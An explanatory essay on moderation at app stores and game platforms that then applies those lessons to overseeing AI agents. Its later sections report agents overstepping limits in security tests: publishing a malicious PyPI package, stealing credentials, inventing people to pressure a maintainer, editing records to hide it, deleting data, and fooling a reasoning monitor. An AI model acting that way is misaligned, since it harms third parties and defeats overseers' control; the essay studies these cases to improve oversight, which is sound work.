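A Roblox game is made of pictures, sounds, 3D objects and scripts, many of which people upload separately. Players add to it by talking and acting while it runs. Roblox's automated systems check uploaded images, sounds, objects and text, and classify voice chat soon after people speak. Human moderators handle doubtful cases and appeals, and label examples to train the automated systems.

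A game can be unacceptable even if every part of it passes review. A bed, a small room and a dance movement may each be harmless, but players can combine them to act out sex. In August 2025, Roblox announced a system that looks for such scenes in running games and shuts down servers where they are common. It also said it would limit social games set in private spaces, such as bedrooms, to age-verified users aged 17 or over. That restriction is crude because it also affects innocent games about home life, but it doesn't require anyone to predict what players will do.

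Roblox reported in 2025 that as little as 0.01% of the content people uploaded over most of the previous year was found to break its rules. That figure counts only the violations Roblox detected, and it combines chat messages with entire games. If people sent 10 billion harmless messages and published a million games, and 10% of the games broke the rules, the overall violation rate would be only 0.001%. Parents would learn more from a separate rate for games, based on a random sample carefully inspected by people and weighted by how long children play each game.

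AI has made it easier to build games on Roblox. Roblox's Assistant writes scripts and arranges scenes from typed requests, and Cube, a model the company released in 2025, makes 3D objects. In early 2026, Roblox also began letting players in some games generate working objects, such as a car they can drive, while they play.

Because these objects appear on request, Roblox has to check both the request and the result within seconds. A filter on requests can block the word "swastika", but a child could describe a cross with four bent arms. A check of the finished object could recognize the shape, but it might also flag a Buddhist temple that uses the symbol properly, and no person would have time to review that decision before the player sees a refusal.

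### Age ratings

Stores rely on developers to describe unsafe content because a reviewer can't play every level of a game or read every conversation in a chat app. Developers fill in a questionnaire about violence, sex, gambling and similar subjects, and the store or an outside body turns the answers into an age rating. Google told the Tech Transparency Project that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on Google Play, but the coalition's system also relies on developers' answers.

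Four of the apps in the January report had quite different ratings in the two stores:

| App | Apple's minimum age | Google Play's minimum age |
|---|---|---|
| DreamFace | 9 | 13 |
| Collart | 12 | None |
| RemakeFace | 17 | None |
| Swapify | 12 | None |

The differences don't prove that anyone lied. The two questionnaires may ask different things, and a face-swap app contains no nudity until a user supplies it, so a developer could honestly declare none. In the April tests, 31 of the nudify apps had ratings that allowed minors to use them. Asking developers what an app *can* produce would be more useful than asking what is in the package. A store could also look up an app's rating in the other store and have someone check any large difference, which would take almost no effort.

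Since 16 November 2026, Apple's questionnaire has included questions about app features, specifically whether an app shares people's locations and whether it offers dating or relationships. The dating question also covers virtual companions that engage a user in sexual or romantic content, and answering yes to it gives the app a minimum age of 18. Developers have until 12 January 2027 to answer both questions for existing apps.

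A false "no" may still go unnoticed for a long time. In *Apple's App Store Enforcement Failure*, an August 2026 post on Apple's forum, a user complained that a Mac app advertising access to Instagram was rated 4+. The user acknowledged that an app's rating and Instagram's own minimum age differ, but pointed out that Apple assigns at least 13+ to social media features when a developer declares them. This is one person's complaint about one app, but if the description was right, a program could have found the contradiction by comparing the app's advertised features with its rating.

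When an app's rating is wrong, the usual consequence seems to be that the rating is corrected. After the April tests, the developer of Uncensored AI renamed the app and raised its rating from 16+ to 18+. The developer of Videa, a video app that Google Play listed as suitable for everyone, promised to change its rating to 18+. Developers who made an honest mistake deserve the chance to correct it. But if the only penalty for a false answer is a later correction, a dishonest developer may as well try the lower rating first and reach more users until somebody complains.

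### Steam's AI label

Valve's AI disclosure rule requires developers to declare any art, sound, text or other content that they made with AI before release and, separately, any content that AI generates while the game is running. When Valve rewrote the rule in January 2026, it clarified that the rule concerns what players see and hear, not tools that help developers work faster, so a vibe-coded game with hand-drawn art may need no label.

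For content made in advance, Steam's AI label mainly serves buyers who care about how artists work or who see AI art as a sign of low effort. It isn't a safety warning, since Valve can check a finished picture for illegal or offensive material the same way whether a person or a model made it.

Content generated during play is closer to the nudify problem, because Valve's reviewers can't see it all beforehand. Valve asks developers of these games to describe the safeguards that keep the AI from producing illegal material, and players can report what gets through. A written description is weak evidence by itself, since Collart told the Tech Transparency Project about its moderation tools while its app was still making bikini pictures from an uploaded photo. Valve would have to test the safeguards with forbidden requests to learn how well they work.

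Valve's reviewers can check some of a developer's answers far more easily than others. A reviewer may find a slot machine in a game whose developer denied that it contains gambling. But if a developer denies using AI for the backgrounds, the images alone may not show whether that is true, and AI-image detectors can wrongly flag the work of human artists. If some buyers avoid games labelled as using AI, honest developers lose sales, while those who hide their use of AI keep these customers unless somebody exposes them. Some developers add the label only after release, so their first buyers don't see it.

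## What human reviewers still decide and how mistakes are corrected

A person still has to decide whether a payment screen would mislead an ordinary customer, or whether one game copies another. Even a rule about a single word can need judgment. Apple bars prices from screenshots and treats "free" as a price, so it rejected a preview that offered "15 free translations". But Caddora points out that an app may advertise "free space" on a disk, and a scanner that only searched for the word would flag both.

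### Sending the riskiest cases to people

In triage, scanners clear most submissions and send only the riskiest to people. If a store with Apple's 378,000 weekly submissions sent 5% of them to human reviewers, the reviewers would get 18,900 cases a week. Five hundred reviewers working 40 hours a week could spend about an hour on each case, instead of three minutes on every submission. The assumption of 500 reviewers may be a little low. PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* reports that Apple had 687 content moderators in June 2026, though some of them check ads or handle intellectual property disputes.

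The drawback is that nobody looks at the other 359,100 submissions, so any harmful one that the scanner rates as safe goes straight to users. Suppose 1% of submissions, or 3,780 a week, are harmful, and reviewers recognize half of those they see in three minutes and 90% in an hour. The value of triage then depends on how many harmful submissions the scanner ranks among the riskiest 5%:

| Arrangement | Caught | Seen by a reviewer but missed | Never seen by a reviewer |
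|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes for every submission | 1,890 | 1,890 | 0 |
| Triage, with 80% of harmful submissions in the top 5% | 2,722 | 302 | 756 |
| Triage, with 50% of harmful submissions in the top 5% | 1,701 | 189 | 1,890 |

With these invented numbers, triage catches more than the three-minute reviews if the scanner sends reviewers at least 56% of the harmful submissions. Scanners can do that for familiar attacks. But skill-vetter missed 71% of the malicious skills in SkillSafetyBench, and triage with a scanner that weak would catch less than the three-minute reviews.

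Triage can also keep a scanner from improving. Google uses the results of manual reviews on Google Play to train its automated models, according to its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). If reviewers saw only flagged apps, their decisions could help reduce false alarms, but the training data would contain no examples of attacks the scanner had missed. The store would have to get those examples from user reports or outside researchers.

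Apple's *App Store* (2025), a risk assessment for EU regulators, repeats the company's promise that people review every app and update before publication. Apple's reviewers are therefore supposed to see every submission, though they may spend much longer on risky ones.

Apple uses triage for apps already in the store. Its *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) describes tools that look for malware, for apps that changed after approval, and for worrying complaints in user reviews. The tools pass suspicious apps to specialists, who decide whether to remove them. If the tools find nothing, presumably no specialist looks at the app again until somebody complains or the developer submits an update.

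### Random audits

A store can find out what its reviews miss by having people thoroughly inspect a random sample of the submissions it approved. The sample has to be random because inspecting only the most suspicious approvals would leave out harmful apps that look safe.

Suppose inspectors check 3,000 random approvals and find nothing harmful. As with 3,000 refusals from a generative app, the store can be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives this limit directly:

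upper limit ≈ 3 / number of approvals checked

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

Even if the audit found no harmful apps, Apple could still be approving many of them. If it still rejects 23% of submissions, as it did in 2025, it approves about 291,000 a week. If 0.1% of those were harmful, that would be about 290 harmful apps every week. If the audit found six harmful apps, the best estimate would be 0.2%, or about 580 a week, with a 95% range from roughly 210 to 1,270.

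At an hour per app, the audit would take 3,000 hours. That is 15% of the hours 500 reviewers work in one week, but about 1% of their hours over three months. A large store could therefore run the audit every quarter.

The inspectors can make mistakes too. If they recognize only half of the harmful apps they see, the upper limit after a clean result doubles to 0.2%. They would also pass an app that stays harmless for its first month, so they should check part of the sample again later.

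*Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) recommends a more efficient way to sample items when estimating recall, the share of harmful items that are caught. Inspectors check a larger share of the items that a classifier rates as risky than of the rest, then weight the results to represent the whole. The paper also warns against plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, because a store that approves everything is 99% accurate if 1% of apps are harmful.

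No store seems to publish a random audit of its approvals, although Google publishes something similar for two of its other services. For Google Maps, people judged a random sample of users' contributions and found that 88% of the automated decisions were correct, with 72% correct for Maltese and 94% for Greek. For YouTube, Google samples views instead of videos. It estimated that 0.14–0.15% of views in the second quarter of 2025 were of material that broke its rules. A store could sample downloads the same way, so that a harmful app with a million users would count for more than one with five users.

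For Google Play, the same document reports only that developers' appeals reversed less than 1% of automated actions. This figure leaves out harmful apps that Google approved, because nobody appeals an approval.

### Reviewers who follow the scanner

A human check adds little if the reviewer accepts the scanner's result without examining the submission. Suppose a scanner passes 20 of 100 harmful submissions. A reviewer who properly examines all 20 and recognizes half of them as harmful reduces the misses to 10. If the reviewer instead trusts the scanner in four cases out of five, only four of the 20 get a proper examination. The reviewer then catches two, and 18 still get through.

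There seems to be no public experiment on how automated reviews affect app store reviewers, but there is one on code review, which is closely related. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez, Tayeb and colleagues (2024) had 29 experts review programs, with and without an automatically generated review to start from. Experts who had one tended to look at the places it mentioned instead of searching the rest of the code. They found more minor problems than experts working alone, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save time.

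Store reviewers might rely on scanners less than these programmers did, because they also try the app and may notice something odd themselves. But they have only a few minutes per submission, which gives them a strong reason to check only what the scanner flags. Both Apple and Google describe their AI tools as a way to direct or speed up human review.

Reviewers can also wrongly reject a legitimate app because a scanner flagged it. But if only one flag in 43 is correct, as in the earlier calculation for skill-vetter, a reviewer who has dismissed 42 false alarms may dismiss the real attack as well.

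A store could measure how much its reviewers defer to the scanner by secretly adding known harmful apps to the review queue. Half of the reviewers would see a false message that the scanner had found nothing, and the other half would see no scanner result. If the first group caught far fewer of the apps, the store would know that its reviewers defer too much. It could then have them record their own verdict before they see the scanner's.

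### Apple's rejection and appeal figures

Apple publishes four figures for 2025 that look as if they might measure its mistakes:

| Figure | Count | What it combines |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions rejected | 2,093,244 | Justified rejections and false alarms |
| Submissions approved after rejection | 387,087 | Apps that developers fixed and apps that Apple misjudged |
| Appeals against the removal of an app | 26,305 | Honest developers and fraudsters hoping to get back in |
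| Apps restored after an appeal | 423 | Corrected mistakes and, possibly, problems that developers fixed |

Approvals after rejection equal 18% of rejections, but the two counts don't correspond case by case. If Apple rejects an app three times and then approves it, that may count as three rejections and one approval. An app rejected in December 2025 and approved in January 2026 would be missing from the 2025 approvals.

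Apple restored 1.6% of the apps whose developers appealed their removal. It says the rate is low because most of the appealed removals involved illegality or fraud. That is plausible, because a fraudster loses nothing by appealing. But Apple both classified those apps and decided the appeals, so the low rate doesn't prove that the removals were right.

The 423 restorations don't measure how many apps Apple wrongly removed. Apple could have reported the same number after wrongly removing 450 apps and restoring almost all of them on appeal, or after wrongly removing 10,000 and restoring few because most developers gave up or lost. The same limitation applies to account closures. Developers appealed 10,127 terminations, and Apple restored 499 accounts, or 4.9%.

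None of these figures counts the bad apps that review missed. Apple's 90,608 app removals for fraud are a better clue because all those apps had been in the store. If that total includes the nearly 59,000 bait-and-switch apps, it also includes about 32,000 others. Some of these may have been fraudulent when Apple approved them, and Apple may have removed others because it closed the developer's account. The total excludes fraud that Apple never discovered.

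Stores can remove an app after many people have already installed it. In the EU, apps that Apple removed in the first half of 2026 had about 260 million downloads, according to PPC Land. That total may include harmless apps that Apple removed because they were outdated, so it doesn't measure how many people installed dangerous ones.

### Template replies and ignored instructions

A developer can correct a problem only if the store explains it. One game company told Mobilegamer.biz in October 2026 that Apple's replies were often generic templates. The head of a small studio described "seemingly automated rejections based on inaccurate conclusions" and said reviewers had overlooked the test accounts and notes the studio supplied. If a reviewer rejects an app because they overlooked the login that Apple requires, the developer has nothing to fix but must still go through another review.

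Apple replied that it explains each violation and works with the developer to fix it, and that how long this takes depends on the developer submitting a version that follows the rules. It also pointed to its new App Review Help website. The reply, as published, doesn't address the complaint that reviewers overlooked test accounts, or whether software made some of the decisions.

A reviewer may have looked at the app even if the rejection is a template. At the 2025 rejection rate, Apple now rejects about 87,000 submissions a week. Spending five minutes on a personal explanation for each would take 7,250 hours, more than a third of 500 reviewers' working time. Standard text is reasonable if it comes with the detail the developer needs, such as which screenshot contains the price. The complaints come from a few anonymous studios, so they can't show how often Apple leaves that detail out.

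Correcting a mistake can take weeks. Google suspended Caddora's app over an old screenshot on 6 November 2026 and refused the first appeal. It accepted a later appeal on 26 November and changed the suspension to a removal, which cleared the strike. By then, Caddora had released the app again under a new name, because Google Play never lets developers reuse the internal identifier of a suspended or removed app.

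A famous app can apparently get a mistake corrected faster. In August 2026, somebody planted illegal content in the messaging app Telegram and reported it anonymously. Apple removed Telegram from the App Store overnight but soon restored it, according to PPC Land.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), an EU law on online platforms, covers app stores. A store that removes or restricts an app must give the developer clear and specific reasons, including the facts and the rule behind the decision and whether it used automation. The developer then has at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the store may not rely on automation alone to make it.

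Platforms also send their reasons for moderation decisions to a public EU database, but these statements may be unreliable. *Trading nuance for scale?* reports that the social network X claimed in its statements to moderate only by hand, but acknowledged in its transparency reports that it used automated tools.

The Act may not help with the template rejections. Apple says apps become subject to content moderation decisions only once they are published. Under that interpretation, the Act's duty to give reasons doesn't cover the two million submissions Apple rejects each year. However, Apple's complaint figures include cases from its App Review Board, which hears developers' appeals.

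The share of complaints that succeed varies enormously. The first row below is worldwide, and the others cover the EU:

| Complaints about | Period | Complaints | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps removed by Apple | 2025 | 26,305 | 423 | 1.6% |
| All kinds of decision by Apple | First half of 2025 | 1,003 decided | 179 | 18% |
| Apple's removals and visibility limits | First half of 2026 | 828 | 268, including 32 in part | 32% |
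| Accounts suspended or closed by Apple | First half of 2026 | 370 | 8 | 2.2% |
| All kinds of decision on Google Play | First half of 2025 | 24,692 decided | 7,179 | 29% |

The reversal rate depends heavily on what people complain about, so the 20-fold increase between the first row and the third almost certainly doesn't reflect an equal rise in carelessness at Apple. The EU figures include complaints about other things, such as deleted user reviews, while many of the worldwide appeals came from developers whom Apple had accused of fraud.

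The reversal rate also depends on whether reversals are divided by complaints or by all actions. Google's 7,179 reversals are 29% of the complaints it decided, but only about 0.2% of the 3.7 million actions it took on Google Play in the same six months. Many of those actions probably concerned user reviews, whose authors have little reason to appeal. Google closed another 8,276 complaints without upholding or reversing the original decision, for example because the developer had fixed the problem.

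Reversal rates in the second half of 2025 ranged from 9.6% for YouTube to 93.5% for the online shop SHEIN, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. That difference is too large to attribute to careless reviewing alone, though Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Digital Services Act provides to a self-graded error rate. Independent experts warned Facebook in 2019 that reversal rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy", according to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*.

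Complaints also correct false alarms far more often than misses. People can complain under the Act when a store ignores their report of an illegal app, but only 154 of Google Play's 32,750 complaints were of this kind. The rest came from people after Google had acted against their app, account or other content. People cheated by an app may not know they can complain, or may only want their money back.

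A developer who loses a complaint can take the dispute to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies decided 11 Google Play cases on their merits and ruled against Google in six. The median case took 86 days. The Act doesn't make the rulings binding, and Google reports that it implemented none of the six against it.

The Act also requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools, as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Apple publishes none. In 2025, it argued that error rates didn't apply to its tools for checking user reviews because people made the decisions. It repeated this argument throughout its August 2026 report, according to PPC Land, although platforms now have to use a standard EU template.

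Apple's own 2025 figures contradict part of that argument. According to a footnote, the roughly 7.1 million items that Apple detected only by automated means include user ratings and reviews "detected and removed solely through automated means". Apple does say that a specialist makes every decision to remove an app. But the tools still influence which live apps the specialists examine, so if a tool misses a harmful app, a specialist may never examine it and correct the error.

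## What store review shows about overseeing the work of AI agents

A company whose AI agents produce more work than its staff can read has the same problem as a store. Suppose ten engineers each direct five agents, and each agent finishes six code changes a day. Reading all 300 changes carefully, at half an hour each, would take 150 hours a day, but the engineers have only 80 hours in total. They can read faster, read only a selection, hand the reading to another program or slow the agents down, all of which stores have tried.

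### Bug reports and code changes at curl

Open-source projects already face this shortage, because anyone can send them work. One of them is curl, a program for transferring data over networks. It has billions of installations, and a small team of maintainers decides which changes go in.

In September 2025, curl was getting three or four reports of possible security flaws a week, which a team of seven assessed, according to maintainer Daniel Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Many AI-written reports were worthless at the time. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) analyze one that described a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports. Since then, few reports have been fabricated, but good ones have arrived in large numbers. For several days in October 2026, curl received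 about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly notes of 24 October (2026). That is about 20 times the rate of a year earlier.

Reports have become harder to review as they have improved. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about an invented function, but a plausible one takes hours or even days to assess. At four hours each, ten reports a day would keep five people busy full-time. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects some users' suggestion to ignore anything made with AI, arguing that the reports are typically accurate and that ignoring a real flaw leaves curl's users exposed.

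The project has also seen a steep rise in pull requests (proposed code changes) made with AI. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their agents produced. The project now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI. Stenberg gives no counts, so it is unclear how large the rise was or how many of the changes were bad.

Since 26 October, curl has handled minor flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg writes in *Scrutinize our assessments* that over 90% of the submissions of the last few years were below high severity. Attackers can now read about these flaws before a fix is out, and Stenberg accepts that risk because the team can't keep up otherwise.

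Reports are much easier to handle when the sender has checked them. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI to find 35 flaws that curl confirmed and published. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) praises the findings as accurate and "backed up by a team of skilled humans". By contrast, on 5 November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for flaws in open-source projects, sent curl a single automated email listing 45 alleged vulnerabilities. The scanner itself rated 44 of them as low severity, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that curl had published 34 of the 45 by 9 November. It had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. About a quarter of the decided reports were therefore real vulnerabilities,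 though some of the others may have been ordinary bugs.

But an Anthropic researcher had used the same scanner in September to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. Under rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. If curl's maintainers had judged the scanner only by its share of correct reports, they might have stopped reading them before reaching this one.

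### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Anthropic has used its Claude models since late 2025 to look for flaws in open-source software, and launched a larger effort, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) publishes how many findings have reached each stage. These are the totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
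| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without outside review, so the stages are not a strict sequence. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step".

Critics cite a lower number of fixes than 629. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 reported but not marked as fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 217 are findings with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied.

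VulnCheck divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates and gets 0.6%. That understates how much maintainers have done, because most candidates never reached them. They had patched about 12% of the 5,087 reported flaws, up from 6% in May (97 of 1,596), according to figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Fixes have grown faster than reports, but the number of unpatched reports has roughly tripled, to almost 4,500. Some of those are recent, and others may be duplicates or false alarms.

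A store can send a faulty app back to its developer, but curl's maintainers have to repair curl themselves. An organisation that runs its own agents also has to repair their faulty work, although it can pay people to do it. Companies that fix their own products seem to manage better than volunteers. Anthropic said in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic has an interest in reporting such successes, and the number of patches doesn't show how many flaws remain.

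The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, which seems to contradict curl's experience. Part of the difference is that Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. Anthropic also gives the firms the most serious findings first, while curl asked for everything. Curl is among the most heavily inspected programs, so it probably has fewer flaws left to find. A larger share of reports will then be wrong, for the same reason that scanners have low precision when few skills are malicious.

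### Agents that submitted harmful code

In 2026, AI agents in security tests also uploaded or submitted malicious code to real projects, although nobody had asked them to attack anyone outside those tests.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was assigned to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model found a document telling the company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

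To register with PyPI, the model needed an email address, which required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for the number and failed, then found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). One was a security company's malware scanner. The package stole credentials from it, and the model used them to get into the company's database.

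The second case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July, it ran a security exercise 122 times, using several models with open internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

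Both tests ran without the safeguards that normally block such behaviour, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But the cases undermine some assumptions reviewers might make about attackers.

The earlier break-even calculation assumed an attacker who wants money. These agents were trying to finish an exercise, and neither a low chance of success nor hours of extra work deterred them. A fee may not deter such an agent either, if it has money to spend. Requirements that it can't meet still stop it, as the phone number requirement did until the agent found a way around it.

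Reviewers can also infer less about intent from a verified identity, because the account behind a harmful submission may belong to a respectable organisation that doesn't know what its agent is doing. AISI noticed only because its security team saw unusual traffic, and Anthropic took months to find some of its incidents. A reviewer who rejects malicious code from a reputable sender should therefore contact the sender as well as block the account.

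Several accounts that support a change may all belong to one agent. Reviewers' own tools can also be targets. The malware scanner that ran the PyPI package had credentials that the package could reach, and AISI found an agent planting instructions for other AI systems. A store that runs submissions in a sandbox should keep anything worth stealing out of that sandbox.

### What carries over from the stores

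Making submissions more expensive works only partly inside an organisation, because an agent doesn't pay the fee itself. Any deterrent has to affect the people who run it. Curl does this by limiting contributors to two open pull requests, so they have to finish one before sending a third. A company could give each team a fixed amount of reviewers' time, so that careless submissions from a team's agents would use up its own share. Anthropic limits itself in a similar way by taking account of how many reports maintainers already have when it contacts them, according to its *About this dashboard*.

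An organisation can also require evidence that is quick to check. Stenberg asks reporters for a short explanation written by a person, a script that triggers the flaw and, if possible, a patch. The script saves the maintainers a lot of work, but it doesn't prove that the behaviour it triggers matters. Stenberg complains that AI models now find strange combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. OSS Scanner sent curl a script with each finding, but most of the findings curl had judged were not vulnerabilities.

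The base-rate calculation applies fully to overseeing AI agents. After its first search, Anthropic checked about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had done. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. They comprised seven runs, or fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts. If one person had spent a minute on each flagged transcript, it would have taken about 77 working years.

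The base rate can vary widely between tasks. In AISI's exercise, agents took unsanctioned action in 8% of runs, a rate high enough that people could reasonably read every run. An organisation that relied on a single average for all its agents would read too little of the dangerous work and too much of the rest.

Random audits are good for measuring common faults, such as code that lacks tests, but they easily miss rare, serious ones. In July, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006. A random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have had about a 12% chance of including any of the six. An organisation has to search specifically for such cases, and the search can have gaps. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and one of them contained the fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting files for METR, an organisation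 that evaluates AI models independently. It would make sense to audit what a search leaves out as well as what it selects.

Limits on what approved work can do are the store practice that applies best to AI agents, because they don't depend on anyone recognizing the harm. An agent that can reach only a copy of the company's data can't delete the original. But somebody has to test that the limit exists. Anthropic stated in its prompts that there was no internet access, and it believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if that had been true. AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and it now wants staff to justify such access each time. Companies can also use staged release, trying an agent's change on a few machines before applying it to all of them.

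### Many copies of one model

A store deals with many developers who mostly make different mistakes, and it can ban the dishonest ones. A company may instead run 1,000 copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 developers each have a 1% chance of making a certain mistake on a given day. The store will see about ten cases a day and soon learn to recognize them. If 1,000 copies of a model have the same 1% chance but always make the mistake together, the company may see no cases for months, even in an audit, and then 1,000 in one day.

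Reviewers can't treat copies of an AI agent as independent. Copies can make similar errors, even though they don't behave identically. In one of Anthropic's tests, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the fictional target. Copies can also help one another. An agent in AISI's exercise left public messages about accounts and files that others could reuse, and later agents found and used them.

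Banning one copy of an AI agent is pointless if the others behave the same way, so the company has to change the model, its instructions or its permissions. That can take longer than closing an account, but a successful change improves every copy at once. In a simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic isn't sure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

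### Actions that can't be withdrawn

A harmful app does nothing to users while it waits in a review queue, but an agent that can send messages or change a database may do damage while it works, before there is a finished product to review. In the attack on the real company, Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A reviewer who read the final result could have reported the harm but not prevented it.

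Removing malware from a store doesn't recover the passwords it stole. Some of an AI agent's actions can't be undone either, but a company can often separate them from the reversible ones. An agent can edit a private copy of a draft without approval, because someone can throw the copy away. Publishing a package, deleting a customer's records or writing to a stranger should wait for a person's approval, or at least for a separate check. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 20 of them are irreversible, a person can review all 20. This works only if the system classifies actions correctly. A command to run a script may look harmless even though the script deletes a database.

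### Records of how the work was done

A company's biggest advantage over a store is that it can record every command its agents run, every result and the reasoning the model writes as it works, while a store sees only the finished product.

Anthropic used such records to correct its own assessment. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, partly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It then reran Mythos 5 from different points in the record and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the targets were real barely changed the model's behaviour unless that evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its behaviour reckless.

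Reruns can also show that a good result was luck. In one run, an unreleased research model stopped its attack once it had identified the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that run, it usually continued the attack. A reviewer who had seen only the original run would have approved of the model's behaviour.

An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence than the record of its actions. Anthropic notes that models don't write down all of their reasoning. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. OpenAI found in tests that its GPT-6 Astra models could evade monitoring of their reasoning when instructed to. A company should keep the records where its agents can't change them, because the agent in AISI's exercise edited its public activity.

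### AI models as reviewers

If people can't read all the work, another model will have to read some of it. How well this works depends on the task. A model can run tests on code, but it is much harder to check whether a research plan is worth a year's effort.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this harder kind of judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. The models had to choose the better proposal in each pair.

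The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way because there were so few pairs. The estimate for human researchers was 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Estimated agreement among the researchers was 53% before the discussions, and 68% afterwards for judgments made with strong confidence. This suggests that one expert's quick reading of a proposal is also weak evidence, and that an organisation may get more from two reviewers who discuss their judgments than from two who work alone.

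A reviewer of either kind who takes careful writing as a sign of careful work will now be wrong more often. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written research proposals with papers that people published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Stenberg similarly describes many AI bug reports as polished but often wrong about security.

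*TASTE* can't show whether models favour their own output, because the same model wrote both proposals in every pair. To find out, a company could have two models do the same tasks, then have each judge both sets of results without being told which model produced them. It could measure shared errors by planting known mistakes in an agent's work and comparing how many a copy of that agent catches with how many an unrelated model catches.

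In an Anthropic test, an AI reviewer accepted an agent's error. The reviewer, a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact, missed the PyPI attack because it accepted Mythos 5's explanation that the environment was simulated. The monitor caught the other incidents it was tested on.

A second copy of the same model can still be useful if it sees different evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the PyPI run, without anything that had come before. They were much more likely to recognize a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack. The error evidently came partly from the long chain of reasoning before each step, which the separate copies hadn't seen. An AI reviewer might therefore do better if it judged an agent's actions and their results before reading the agent's explanation.
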